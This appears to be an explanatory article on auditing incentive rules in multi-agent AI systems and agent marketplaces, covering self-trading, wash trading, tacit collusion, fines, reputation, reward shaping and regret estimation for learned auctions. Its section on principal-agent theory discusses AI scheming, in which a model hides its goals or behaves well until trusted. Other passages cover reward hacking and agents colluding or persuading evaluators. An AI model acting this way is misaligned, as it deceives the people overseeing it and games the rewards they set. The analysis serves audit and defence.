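# Auditing incentives in multi-agent AI systems and marketplaces

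## What an incentive audit looks for

An incentive audit tests whether a system's rules make unwanted behaviour profitable for its agents. It applies to systems where several AI agents deal with each other, such as a company pipeline in which one model hands subtasks to others, a marketplace where software agents buy and sell services, or a market where competing sellers let algorithms set their prices. In each, somebody has decided what earns a payment, a higher rank or the next job. An auditor tries to find out whether an agent could collect that reward without doing what the designer wanted, and whether real agents are likely to discover how.

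Such markets already exist, mostly for very small sums. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the number of AI-agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. It also counts over 160 million payments, in the year before June 2026, through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as it requests it. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, studied 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. Nobody reviews a nine-cent purchase by hand, so buying agents have to lean on ratings and rankings, and a seller can work on those directly. (Identity counts flatter the market. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, came with a valid file and at least one service address.)

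### Terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses among actions and gets a payoff from the result: a language model with tools and a wallet, a pricing program, or the operator who runs either one. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns what agents do or report into outcomes and payments. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, follow standard economics in splitting it in two. A decision rule picks the outcome x and a transfer rule sets the payment m, so an agent ends up with

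v = u(x, θ) + m

where u is the value it places on the outcome and θ is whatever it knows privately. The *reward rule* is the part of the mechanism that assigns payoffs. In a marketplace it covers fees and bonuses; in a training set-up it is the score the model learns from.

Economists call the party that delegates work the principal. The principal can't see everything the other party knows or does. A seller knows the car is bad before the sale, and a worker can slack off after being hired. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the second case with a gold mine. A strike brings the owner $2,000, and a poor result brings $500. Hard work raises the chance of a strike from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the worker shirks, the owner pays as little as possible, and expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a strike makes hard work worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected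 profit to about $1,433. The bonus works partly because the worker can't fake a gold strike, whereas ratings and trade counts are much easier to fake.

An agent's *best response* is the strategy that earns it most, given what the others do. When all agents play best responses at once, so that none gains by changing its own strategy alone, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*. *Regret* measures how far an agent is from that point. If the agent did a and could have done a′, its regret is

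max over a′ of v(a′, others) − v(a, others)

with the others' actions the same in both terms. At a Nash equilibrium everyone's regret is zero, which says nothing about whether the outcome is any good. A market where every seller posts fake reviews can be an equilibrium.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is each agent's best choice. The usual guarantee covers one agent at a time, so two agents who coordinate may still gain, and so may one operator who runs two accounts as if they were unrelated. The security literature calls these false identities Sybils. An *incentive exploit* is a strategy that raises an agent's payoff while defeating the purpose of the rule.

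### An empty trade

Take a task marketplace that charges the seller a fee of 2 credits per trade and, to encourage good work, pays the seller 5 credits for each top rating. One operator opens two accounts. Account A buys a task from account B for 10 credits, B delivers nothing, and A gives B the top rating. A is down 10 credits. B is up 10, minus the fee, plus the bonus: 13. The operator is 3 credits richer and nobody has done any work. With price p, fee f and bonus b, the sum is

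−p + (p − f + b) = b − f

The price cancels. The operator can pass the same few credits back and forth all day, and a hundred rounds bring in 300.

A ban on self-rating is easy to evade. The contract in ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, rejects any rating from an agent's registered owner or operator. But as Xiong and colleagues point out, an operator only has to fund a new wallet and rate from there.

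Setting the bonus below the fee works better, because it doesn't require anyone to know who owns which account. With a bonus of 1 credit, every empty trade loses 1 credit, and more accounts or more rounds only lose more. (The operator must really bear the fee, of course. A volume discount for busy sellers could bring the exploit back.)

Operators can still profit from buying fake ratings at a loss, because buyers choose sellers by rating and a top rating is therefore worth more than the bonus. Twenty fake ratings now cost 20 credits, but if the better rank brings in one extra job with a profit of 30, the operator gains 10 overall. The exploit pays whenever a fake rating attracts later business worth more than f − b. On Base, one of the blockchains that host ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of pushing an agent's average score past 90 out of 100 at $0.0027. They put median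 payments to an agent at $0.70, about 259 times as much. The $0.70 is turnover, and nobody has measured how much of it a better rating would bring in, but a small fraction could cover the cost of the fake ratings.

Traders made the same calculation with real money in January 2022 on LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital tokens, often art). LooksRare divided a daily pool of its own tokens among users in proportion to their trading volume that day. *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) attributes 84.79% of the marketplace's volume to wash trading, in which colluding accounts trade with each other to fake activity. The data end on 18 January, about a week after the launch, so the figure covers only the marketplace's first days. Of the 457 wash trading operations that claimed rewards, 365 made a profit after fees. In one, two accounts sold the same NFT back and forth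 eight times in under an hour, paid about 115 ether in costs and made a profit of roughly $1.1 million.

Unlike a flat bonus, a shared reward pool pays each trader an amount that depends on how much the others trade. If the pool is worth P and total volume is V, a small trader earns about P/V per dollar traded. Ignoring network charges, a fake trade is profitable as long as P/V exceeds the fee rate, so fake volume can keep growing until V reaches P divided by that rate. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) gives LooksRare's fee as 2%, which puts the limit at 50 times the pool. At the 0.5% fee its rival X2Y2 charged to attract users, the limit is 200 times the pool. Raising the fee or shrinking the pool lowers the limit, but fake trading remains profitable until honest volume alone exceeds it. LooksRare tried both, and *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reports that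 many traders seemed to continue fake trading anyway.

### Three faults that look alike

Self-trading results from a reward rule that pays for the wrong thing, and it can occur even when the agents work properly. An auditor tests for this fault by deriving or searching for the strategy that earns the most. The repair is to change what the rule pays for. Retraining the agents is a poor substitute, because an operator who replaces them with agents that self-trade will still collect the money.

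Sometimes the rule is sound but a counterparty can mislead an agent. For example, a buying agent might pay 10 credits for a task worth 4 because the seller's description contained a false claim. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, study two versions of this problem. In one, an agent with private information omits or invents details in a report that agents further down the line act on. In the other, a negotiator who knows the other side's constraints uses them to set its offers and take as much of the surplus as it can. An auditor can test for this weakness by setting a hostile counterparty against the agent and measuring the loss. Cutting the bonus on top ratings would not fix it, so the repair has to change the agent's training, what it can verify, or how much it may spend unsupervised.

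These two can be hard to distinguish, and one incident can need two repairs. Huang and colleagues classify both as incentive exploitation, which is reasonable because the misreporting agent is also responding to a payoff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), however, treats separately the risks in which the agents' incompetence or vulnerability matters more than their objectives.

Joint behaviour is harder to attribute to any one agent. The standard case is *tacit collusion*, in which sellers restrain their competition without any agreement because each expects the others to punish undercutting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that "collude", applied to a program, describes a pattern of behaviour and its effects and does not imply humanlike intent. Huang and colleagues found that simulated seller agents could drift into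 high prices with no explicit channel for coordinating. In a queue for cheap computing time, two agents could end up fast-tracking each other while the rest waited. An inspector who looked at one seller would see only the normal behaviour of setting a price and reacting to rivals.

The test has to cover the group of agents and distinguish collusion from prices that are high for other reasons. Telling the agents to behave is a weak remedy. Huang and colleagues report that warnings and fairness instructions were often insufficient when the exploitative strategy still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment enforced the instruction. *Institutional AI* (2026) draws on remedies that human institutions use against cartels, including sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, monitoring and changes to the market's structure. It also notes that it is still unclear where harmful collusion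 ends and useful cooperation begins.

### Why learning agents change the task

A conventional check of a fee schedule could assume that most users would never look for a loophole. Learning agents do so as a by-product of learning, because they try variations and keep those that increase their reward. Helou (2026) argues in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* that two common simplifications fail here. Machine learning usually takes its data as given, but agents change their behaviour when the rules change. These agents are also still learning about their environment, which classical economics usually assumes players already know.

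Helou describes a small simulation in which an agent moves towards a goal and can choose a fast action that pollutes, a slower one that pollutes less, or a detour that cleans up pollution but lowers its reward. The agent learns by trial and error from its own reward, which ignores pollution, so it overwhelmingly settles on the fast action. When the rule-setter adds a flat subsidy for the detour, the agent takes it more often and pollution falls.

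The paper assumes that, with high probability, the agent's total regret over T episodes stays below C·T^κ, where C is a constant and κ is less than 1. Its average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. If the rules stay fixed and an exploit earns 3 credits more per episode than anything else, each episode in which the agent passes it up adds at least 3 to its regret, so the agent can pass it up at most C·T^κ/3 times. With C = 30 and κ = ½, the agent can pass up the exploit in at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes (10%) and at most 10,000 of the first million (1%).

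This is an assumption about agents, and Helou does not measure whether deployed agents meet it. An agent that cannot open a second account will never find the self-trade, however long it trains. But a language model that can read the published fee schedule may not need thousands of episodes to find it. People did not need that many attempts. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) dates the peak of NFT wash trading to 11 January 2022, one day after LooksRare launched.

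Audit results also go out of date quickly because the agents learn. A strategy that was a best response with a 5-credit bonus may be useless with a 1-credit bonus, and the agents will then move to something the auditor has not tested. The same happens when rivals change. In the shared pool, an empty trade that makes money on a quiet day loses money on a busy one. Testing today's agents against today's rules therefore only shows how that combination behaves. Even if those agents find no exploit, the rules may still allow one, and the agents can find it soon after the audit.

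### What the auditor can see

Which of these questions an auditor can investigate depends on what they have access to. The written rules are enough to calculate b − f and, for some reward rules, to prove that no agent can gain by misreporting. With the code, the auditor can check what the designer actually built. Xiong and colleagues found that ERC-8004's rating contract puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 could reduce that average to zero. This applies to a plain average over all raters, which the specification itself warns against. With a simulator, the auditor can try thousands of strategies without hurting anyone, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator's resemblance to the real market.

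Logs record what agents did, but they provide weaker evidence of who was behind those actions and what would have happened under other rules. Using public records, Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated, chiefly because the reviewers' wallets traced back to a common first funder. This is strong circumstantial evidence of coordination, but it doesn't prove that reviewers with the same funder were working toward the same purpose.

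An auditor with only an ordinary account can trade, rate and watch. Researchers who study audits of single AI models call this black-box access, and they disagree about how much an auditor can do with it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the necessary minimum, since it yields evidence about the actual system and the auditor can easily repeat a query. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can also inspect a model's internals, or its documentation and training data, can mount stronger attacks and design more targeted tests. The case for fuller access is stronger in marketplaces, where tests are harder to repeat. A test purchase costs money and leaves a rating, and other agents may learn from it, so the next test runs on a slightly different system.

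Who can grant access depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single owner can give an auditor access to everything. In a shared system, each member can open up only its own part unless the agreement provides for more. An open market has no central authority to grant access, but if it runs on a public blockchain, anyone can read the transaction log, which is how both the LooksRare and the ERC-8004 studies got their data.

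## What can be proved from the rules alone

For some rules, an auditor can prove from the text alone that participants never gain by lying. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The proof fails for a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid.

### Truthful bidding

Suppose an agent values an hour of computing time at 10 credits, and call the highest rival bid B. In a second-price auction, the agent pays B if it wins, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price. If B is 8, a bid of 10 wins and earns 2 credits, while a bid of 7 loses. If B is 12, a bid of 10 loses, while a bid of 13 wins, and the agent pays 12 credits for something worth 10. Whatever B is, no other bid does better than 10. Economists call such a strategy dominant, or more precisely weakly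 dominant, because other bids often do equally well (Krishna, *Auction Theory*, 2009). Neither the agent nor the auditor needs to forecast rival bids to identify this strategy.

In a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 credits gains nothing by winning with a bid of 10. If the highest rival bid, B, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, a bid of x wins with probability x/10 and then earns 10 − x. The expected gain, x(10 − x)/10, is highest at x = 5, where it is 2.5 credits. The best bid depends on what the bidder assumes about its rivals, so an auditor can't work it out from the rules alone. Experienced bidders all bid below their valuations, and the auction may still work well enough, but any part of the system that treats those bids as honest valuations will be wrong.

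The second-price result also applies only when one bidder is choosing one bid and a real rival sets the price. A seller who can see the bids may add a fake one at 9.9 and take nearly all the agent's gain. If the only two bidders value the hour at 10 and 8, they save 8 credits between them when the lower-value bidder stays out.

### Hidden ability and hidden effort

In an auction, each agent submits one number. Most delegated work also depends on how good the agent is and how hard it tries, and the buyer may see neither. Economists call the problem of hidden ability *adverse selection* and the problem of hidden effort *moral hazard*.

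Suppose half the coding agents in a marketplace deliver work worth 10 credits to a buyer and spend 7 on computation, while the other half deliver work worth 2 and spend 1. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 6, the average value. At that price the good agents lose a credit on every job, so they leave. Buyers then realise the remaining work is worth 2 and pay 2. The market loses the surplus of 3 credits that each job by a good agent would have created.

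The buyer can do better by offering a choice of two contracts. One pays 2 credits for untested work. The other pays 9, but only if the work passes a hidden test that good agents pass 90% of the time and poor agents 20%. Good agents expect 8.1 credits from the tested contract, which leaves them 1.1 after costs. Poor agents would keep only 0.8 from it, so they take the untested contract, which leaves them 1. Because each type chooses a different contract, the buyer doesn't have to ask agents how good they are. An auditor can also calculate that this sorting fails once the tested contract pays more than 10, because poor agents then expect to earn more by taking it.

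A similar inequality applies to effort. If hard work costs an agent c and raises the chance of success by Δ, a bonus w for success makes the work worthwhile when Δw ≥ c. In the gold-mine example from Rauba and colleagues, Δ is one third and c is 10, so a worker who maximises expected income would need a bonus of $30, not the paper's $100. A bonus is still justified, but the smaller one would raise the owner's expected profit from about $1,433 to $1,480. A worker who dislikes risk would need more than $30, but the paper does not assume risk aversion.

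Sharing a reward among a team weakens the incentive to work. Suppose five agents split a team reward equally, and each can do work that costs it 4 credits and adds 10 to the total. An agent that works gets back only 2 of the 10 credits it adds, so it loses 2 credits by working, whatever the others do. Each would net 6 credits if all five worked, but if each follows its own interest, none works and they all get nothing. With n agents, an agent gains from working only if the value it adds, divided by n, exceeds its cost, so free-riding gets worse as the team grows. Paying each agent for its own contribution fixes this if someone can measure contributions. If only the team total is visible, giving every agent the full 10 credits for each contribution restores the incentive but means paying out 50 credits for 10 credits of value.

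Paying an agent for measured work can distort how it divides its effort. A support agent might divide ten units of computation between closing tickets, which the system counts, and checking its answers, which the system doesn't. If it earns any bonus per ticket, however small, every unit spent on checking reduces its pay, so it spends all ten on closing tickets. With a flat fee, it has no reason to favour either activity and may follow its instructions. The bonus can therefore lead to worse work than a flat fee. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, connects the same problem in paid advice to economic research from the early 1990s, which predicts that agents will optimise the measure instead of the objective.

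### Does the theory fit AI agents?

Rauba and colleagues argue that designers should treat multi-agent AI systems in general as principal-agent problems. Their first premise is that agents working on subtasks receive information the supervisor doesn't automatically get, because they have their own prompts, tools and context windows (the limited text a model can take in at once). Their second is that fully informing the supervisor would be difficult. A human may need longer to check the work than to do it, and can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reflect how it reached its answer. If the supervisor is a language model, the combined records of many agents can overflow its own context window. So some relevant information stays hidden, and if the agents' goals differ from the supervisor's, they can benefit from hiding it.

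The paper applies this to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal doesn't share. When a model secretly works against its instructions now, the problem is moral hazard. When a model behaves well until it is trusted and then exploits that trust, the problem is adverse selection, because the model conceals what type of agent it is.

The premises about information are convincing, but the one about goals is weaker. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that real actors don't maximise utility by saying that developers explicitly train and deploy language-model agents to optimise objectives. But developers seldom train agents on the payment rule used in deployment. A 5-credit bonus matters to an operator who keeps the credits and can replace an agent that fails to earn them. The same bonus may have no more influence than any other line in the prompt on a model inside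 a company pipeline that has no use for credits. The theory therefore fits operators, and agents trained on the reward in question, better than it fits a model that has only been told about a payment.

Rauba and colleagues also concede that "contract" is ill-defined for AI agents, which matters because the textbook distinction depends on whether the agent hides something before or after signing one. They suggest treating public deployment as the moment of contracting. The paper reports no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show that bonuses or menus change what models do. It also gives little attention to the fact that the owner of an AI agent, unlike an employer, can often log every action, or run a copy of the agent on the same task and compare the results. If reading all of these records is impractical, the owner may still be able to read a random sample.

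### Inspections and fines

Let g be the gain from cheating, p the probability that the owner detects a given act of cheating, and F the fine. An agent that the owner catches loses the gain and pays the fine, so cheating earns (1 − p)g − pF on average. It doesn't pay when

pF ≥ (1 − p)g

With a gain of g = 10 credits and a detection rate of p = 0.05, the right-hand side is 9.5, so the fine must be at least 190 credits. The minimum fine falls to 40 credits at a detection rate of 20% and rises to 990 at 1%. If the agent keeps its gain even when caught, the condition becomes pF ≥ g, and the minimum fine at a 5% detection rate rises from 190 to 200 credits.

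The detection probability p is the inspection rate multiplied by the chance that an inspection catches cheating. An owner who checks one job in ten, with a check that catches half of all cheating, has a p of 5%. If checks also lead to fines for honest work with probability q, the fine has to be at least (1 − p)g/(p − q), because honest agents are sometimes fined too. With q at 0.5%, the minimum fine rises from 190 to 211 credits, and honest agents lose about 1.06 credits per job to wrongful fines. If an honest job makes a profit of only 1 credit before these fines, honest agents will leave, which recreates the problem of hidden ability.

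Agents must also be unable to predict inspections. Della Penna proves this for a related scheme, in which a lottery sends some paid advice to an independent evaluator. If a report can influence its own chance of an audit, the adviser will deviate only where that chance is low. A marketplace could truthfully claim an average detection rate of 5% while catching 9% of cheating on large jobs and 1% on small ones. A fine of 190 would then stop cheating on the large jobs but leave it profitable on small jobs with the same g.

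Finally, the owner has to be able to collect the fine. If the owner holds only a 40-credit deposit, an operator can abandon the account and lose no more than that, so p must be at least 20%, however large the fine in the rules is.

### Reputation with disposable identities

A marketplace without deposits has to rely on the threat of lost business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this threat. In the model, an agent handles a volume of business v, which grows with its rating and the length of its record. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume. An agent that cheats takes a larger share θ of its current volume once, then pays a re-entry cost and starts again with almost no reputation. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to next period's income relative to this period's, and it is closer to 1 when clients arrive often.

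When reputations change very slowly, staying honest forever is worth fv/(1 − β), and cheating is worth θv plus the small value of a fresh start. A better reputation raises the volume v, which increases both values. If θ(1 − β) is less than f, the value of honesty increases more, so a better reputation strengthens the agent's incentive to stay honest. If θ(1 − β) is greater than f, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation.

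The paper's baseline has θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a restart at 1% of the maximum volume. With β = 0.95, θ(1 − β) is 0.035, which is below f, and at full volume (v = 1) honesty is worth 1.2 and cheating about 0.66. With β = 0.9, θ(1 − β) rises to 0.07, which is above f, and at full volume honesty is worth 0.6 and cheating about 0.655. Under the paper's formula for this slow-moving case, an agent below roughly 45% of the maximum volume does best to stay honest, and one above it does best to cheat. A buyer who looks for the longest and cleanest record would be choosing among the agents most tempted to cheat. These parameters are illustrative, and the paper leaves a comparison with real market data to future work.

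Gatta and colleagues prove that forcing a caught agent to start a new account makes cheating less attractive than if it kept its old account with a lower score, when the value of any given reputation is held fixed. Their numerical solutions generally agree. Starting from nothing destroys more of the agent's future income, because an agent with a lowered score still keeps part of the record it built up. This result runs against the usual worry about throwaway accounts. An auditor should therefore measure both the price of registering a new account and how quickly that account can attract as much business as the old one.

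Deposits can fill the gap. Suppose the market requires a deposit proportional to an agent's volume and confiscates it if the agent cheats, and that tying up the money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period. If the agent ignores the future, the deposit must be about 61% of its volume to remove the immediate gain from cheating, leaving aside the cost of doing good work. With β = 0.9 and slowly changing reputations, about 8% is enough, because the agent also has future fees to lose. Since larger deposits have a cost, this difference is a reason not to set them by the one-period calculation alone. Gatta and colleagues also find that a higher deposit never increases the effort that agents who stay honest put into quality, and can reduce it.

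### Proof against false identities

That model covers an operator who replaces one identity with another, but an operator can also run several at once. A rule is *proof against false identities* if no operator can gain by using more than one identity, whatever the other participants do.

A buyer can't gain by bidding from extra accounts in a second-price auction of a single item, because an extra bid can raise the price or leave it unchanged but can't lower it. A buyer can sometimes gain this way in the natural extension to several items, where the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, and each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy in that auction if each bidder has only one account.

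Suppose two computing slots are for sale. A rival values the pair at 10 credits and a single slot at nothing, and an operator values the pair at 8. If the operator bids honestly, it loses. Suppose it instead opens two accounts, and each bids 9 for a different slot. Their bids total 18, so both accounts win. Without the first account, the rival would win the pair, and the bidders other than the first account would get a total value of 10. With the first account, those bidders get 9, all of it from the second account's slot. The first account therefore pays the difference, which is 1, and the second account pays 1 by the same calculation. The operator gets a pair it values at 8 for 2 credits, and the rival, who valued the pair more, gets nothing.

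Peer review can fail in the same way. Scoring an agent using only other agents' reports is meant to stop it from influencing its own evaluation. Della Penna points out that this doesn't work when one economic actor controls several of the identities, since the "other" reports may be its own.

### Rewards used in training

Designers who train agents often add intermediate rewards to the score because the reward for the real goal comes too late to guide learning. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) describes a well-known failure of this approach in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Targets along the course gave bonus points meant to help the agent race, but the agent could score highest by ignoring the race and hitting the targets.

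A small version shows why. An agent can move back and forth between places A and B. It gets 1 point each time it arrives at A and 5 points for finishing the task, which ends the game. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.9. The agent reaches A every second step, so if the first arrival comes now, circling forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26 points. Finishing at once is worth 5, so the agent prefers to circle forever.

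Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for a move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once with matching discounts, so all the terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state. This adds the same constant to every strategy's total, so the best strategy stays the same. For example, with Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, moving from B to A earns 0.9 and moving back loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and the round trip earns exactly zero. Single moves can still earn points, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, but no strategy can raise its total by looping.

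The cancellation doesn't depend on how one state leads to the next, so it holds even when other agents are changing the state. Each agent's best response therefore remains the same, though learning agents may settle on a different equilibrium. The cancellation does not fix a bad original goal.

The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) reproduces in full. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which every strategy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. That environment may not be the one under audit, so a reward that fails the test may be exploitable there, but the failure does not prove it.

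Small departures from the theorem's conditions can matter. When a task ends, the potential of the final state is left over, and an agent may choose where to stop to collect it. Setting the potential to zero at every end state removes the problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a subtler case. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward of a common type into a potential-based one, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can still change the optimal strategy.

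### Checks an auditor can run

These results suggest calculations that need only the rules and a spreadsheet. For self-trading, the profit per trade is the bonus minus the fee, but real schedules have tiers, so the auditor has to add up a whole sequence of trades. Suppose the bonus is 1.5 credits and the fee is 2, falling to 1 after an account's hundredth sale. The first hundred self-trades lose 50 credits in total, so an auditor who checked only a new account would pass the rule. But each later trade earns half a credit, so the operator breaks even at trade 200 and profits from then on.

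To test splitting, let h(w) be what the rules pay one account for an amount of work w, after all fees. An operator gains by dividing the work between two accounts whenever

h(w₁) + h(w₂) > h(w₁ + w₂)

A 3-credit welcome bonus rewards operators who split into several accounts, and so does a fee exemption on each account's first ten jobs. Volume bonuses instead reward operators who merge their accounts. If an account with no work earns nothing, only payment in strict proportion to work removes both incentives. Where the payment also depends on how many accounts exist, the auditor has to recount them after a split. For example, if ten accounts share a pool of 100 credits equally, an operator with one account gets 10 credits. If it opens a second, there are eleven accounts, and it gets two elevenths of the pool, or about 18 credits.

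To check for loops, the auditor draws each state of an order or account as a point and each permitted action as an arrow, labelled with what it pays. An agent can earn money without making progress by repeating any closed path with a positive total, and standard shortest-path algorithms can find such a path even in a large diagram. The arrows have to include cancellations, refunds and re-registration, because designers tend to consider these separately from the reward. For example, a buyer might pay 100 credits, receive 5 in cashback, and return the purchase for a full refund. If the rules don't also reverse the cashback, the buyer earns 5 credits each time.

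All three calculations leave out the value of a better ranking, which the auditor must estimate separately.

### Where proof runs out

A proof about best responses describes what an agent could gain, but language models don't always find their best response. One model may bid below its true value in a second-price auction even though it gains nothing by doing so, and another may miss a profitable loop for months. Della Penna points out that guarantees of this kind don't establish whether a particular model will find the strategy in question. However, if a proof of honesty and its assumptions hold, a more capable agent can't find a profitable lie that a weaker one missed.

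Rules that depend on a language model's judgement are harder. Della Penna studies markets for advice, in which agents submit free-form reports, a buyer acts on them, and an evaluator, often a model, later determines what each adviser earns. A report is supposed to influence the buyer's decision. If it also influences the evaluation of its own author, the adviser can earn more by persuading the evaluator than by being right. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains the best choice if

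γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ, earlier a discount factor, is the amount by which honest advice outscores the best alternative under independent evaluation. D is what the adviser could gain outside the score by steering the decision, such as a follow-up contract. L is the range of possible payments, and ε is the largest difference in the probability of any set of verdicts between the actual evaluation and the independent one.

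Suppose payments range from 0 to 10 credits, honest advice has an advantage of 3, and steering the decision is worth 1. The condition then requires ε below 0.1. If the evaluator's verdicts can be off by 15 percentage points (ε = 0.15), the right-hand side is 4, which exceeds 3, so the guarantee no longer holds. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general, because Della Penna constructs a case in which an adviser who panders to a biased evaluator gains exactly the amount that factor allows for.

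Larger payments help only against D. Doubling all payments doubles both γ and L, so larger payments can outweigh an adviser's large outside interest, but an adviser who can sway the evaluator also earns more from doing so. In the example, at 15 points, γ and 2Lε are both 3, and no multiple of the payments restores the guarantee. Random audits work better, because sending slightly more than a third of cases to the independent evaluator brings the effective ε below 0.1.

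An auditor can't read ε from the rules, because it depends on a model's behaviour. Splitting the work into separate prompts for "decision" and "evaluation" doesn't make the two independent, since one model may carry the same biases into both. Tests can establish a lower bound on ε by finding reports that shift the verdict. But Della Penna argues that when verdicts can take many forms, no feasible number of tests can establish an upper bound.

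The designer has to build any upper limit into the evaluator. The designer can, for example, add enough randomness that changing a single report can't multiply the probability of any verdict by more than a set factor. A factor of about 1.11 keeps ε at or below 0.1, measured against an evaluation that never sees the report. The randomness also makes honest advice harder to recognise, which reduces γ. Della Penna leaves the exact trade-off open.

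## Computing the most profitable misreport

An auditor often cannot prove that agents do best by reporting truthfully, and sometimes they don't. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, point out that most mechanisms in practical use are not incentive compatible, including nearly every auction that takes bids on bundles of items. For such a mechanism, an auditor wants to know how much an agent can gain by misreporting. An auditor who has the code can run it on false reports and compare what the agent earns from each.

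### Ex-post regret

The quantity to compute is an agent's regret when it reports honestly. For an agent with true values θ,

ex-post regret = max over b of u(b, others) − u(θ, others)

where b is any report the agent could submit and u is its payoff, always calculated with its true values. "Ex post" means that the agent chooses its lie knowing what the others have reported. Suppose an agent values an item at 10 credits and its only rival bids 6. In a first-price auction the honest bid wins and earns nothing, while a bid just above 6 earns almost 4, so the ex-post regret is 4. In a second-price auction it is zero, whatever the rival bids.

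A *profile* is one set of values for all the agents. The auditor draws many profiles from the distribution expected in the market and averages the regret over them, assuming that every agent except the one being tested is honest. The sample also covers strategic rivals in principle because, as Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) note in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, any strategic bid a rival might make could also be an honest bid from a rival with different values. The average can still mislead if lying makes some combinations of bids common that would be rare among honest agents.

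Trying every report works only for very small auctions. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) allows 1,000 possible bids per item, so each bidder has a million possible reports with two items and 10³⁰ with ten. An exhaustive search of a two-item auction with five bidders took 86 hours.

### The standard search

Auditors therefore climb towards good lies. *Gradient ascent* starts from some report b, works out which small change would raise the payoff fastest, takes a step in that direction and repeats:

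b ← b + γ∇u(b)

Here ∇u(b) is the direction of steepest increase and γ sets the step size. The search can end at a local maximum that is not the highest, so the auditor repeats it from many random starting reports and keeps the best result. The outcome depends on the number of starts, the number of steps and γ.

The method needs a payoff that changes smoothly with the report. In a first-price auction, a losing bid and a slightly higher losing bid both earn nothing, so a search that starts there never moves. The method works better on auctions run by neural networks because they typically give each bidder a probability of winning that changes gradually with the bids.

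This measure became popular through work on neural-network auctions. Economists have known the revenue-maximising truthful auction for one item since 1981, but not the one for two bidders and two items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained a network called RegretNet to approximate such auctions. It takes bids as input and outputs each bidder's payment and chance of winning each item. During training, an inner loop takes 25 gradient steps to search for a more profitable misreport for each bidder. An outer loop then adjusts the network to raise revenue, with a penalty for what bidders gained by misreporting. The weight on this penalty grows as long as misreporting remains profitable.

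Dütting and colleagues tested the finished auctions on 10,000 new profiles, with 1,000 random starts and 2,000 steps for each search. In the small auctions, average regret was below 0.001, with each item worth between 0 and 1 in the simplest cases. With one bidder and two items, revenue was 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 that the best truthful auction can earn, which they attribute to the small remaining regret. An auditor who knows the theoretical maximum can make the same comparison, since revenue clearly above it means that the auction isn't truthful. Dütting and colleagues also warn that their optimiser may not reach the best solution, because the problem has many local peaks.

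Later designs kept regret as the measure and changed the network or the training. In Rahme's ALGnet, training is a game between an auctioneer network and a second network that proposes misreports. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) introduced RegretFormer. Each design had its own settings for the final search for misreports, and the reported regret was low for each.

### How much the search missed

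You et al. tested each of three trained auctions with the search settings of all three. The table gives the average regret found with 3 bidders and 10 items, each item worth between 0 and 1.

| Auction | RegretNet's search (1,000 starts, 2,000 steps, γ = 0.1) | ALGnet's search (300 starts, 300 steps, γ = 0.001) | RegretFormer's search (1 start, 1,000 steps, γ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
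| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

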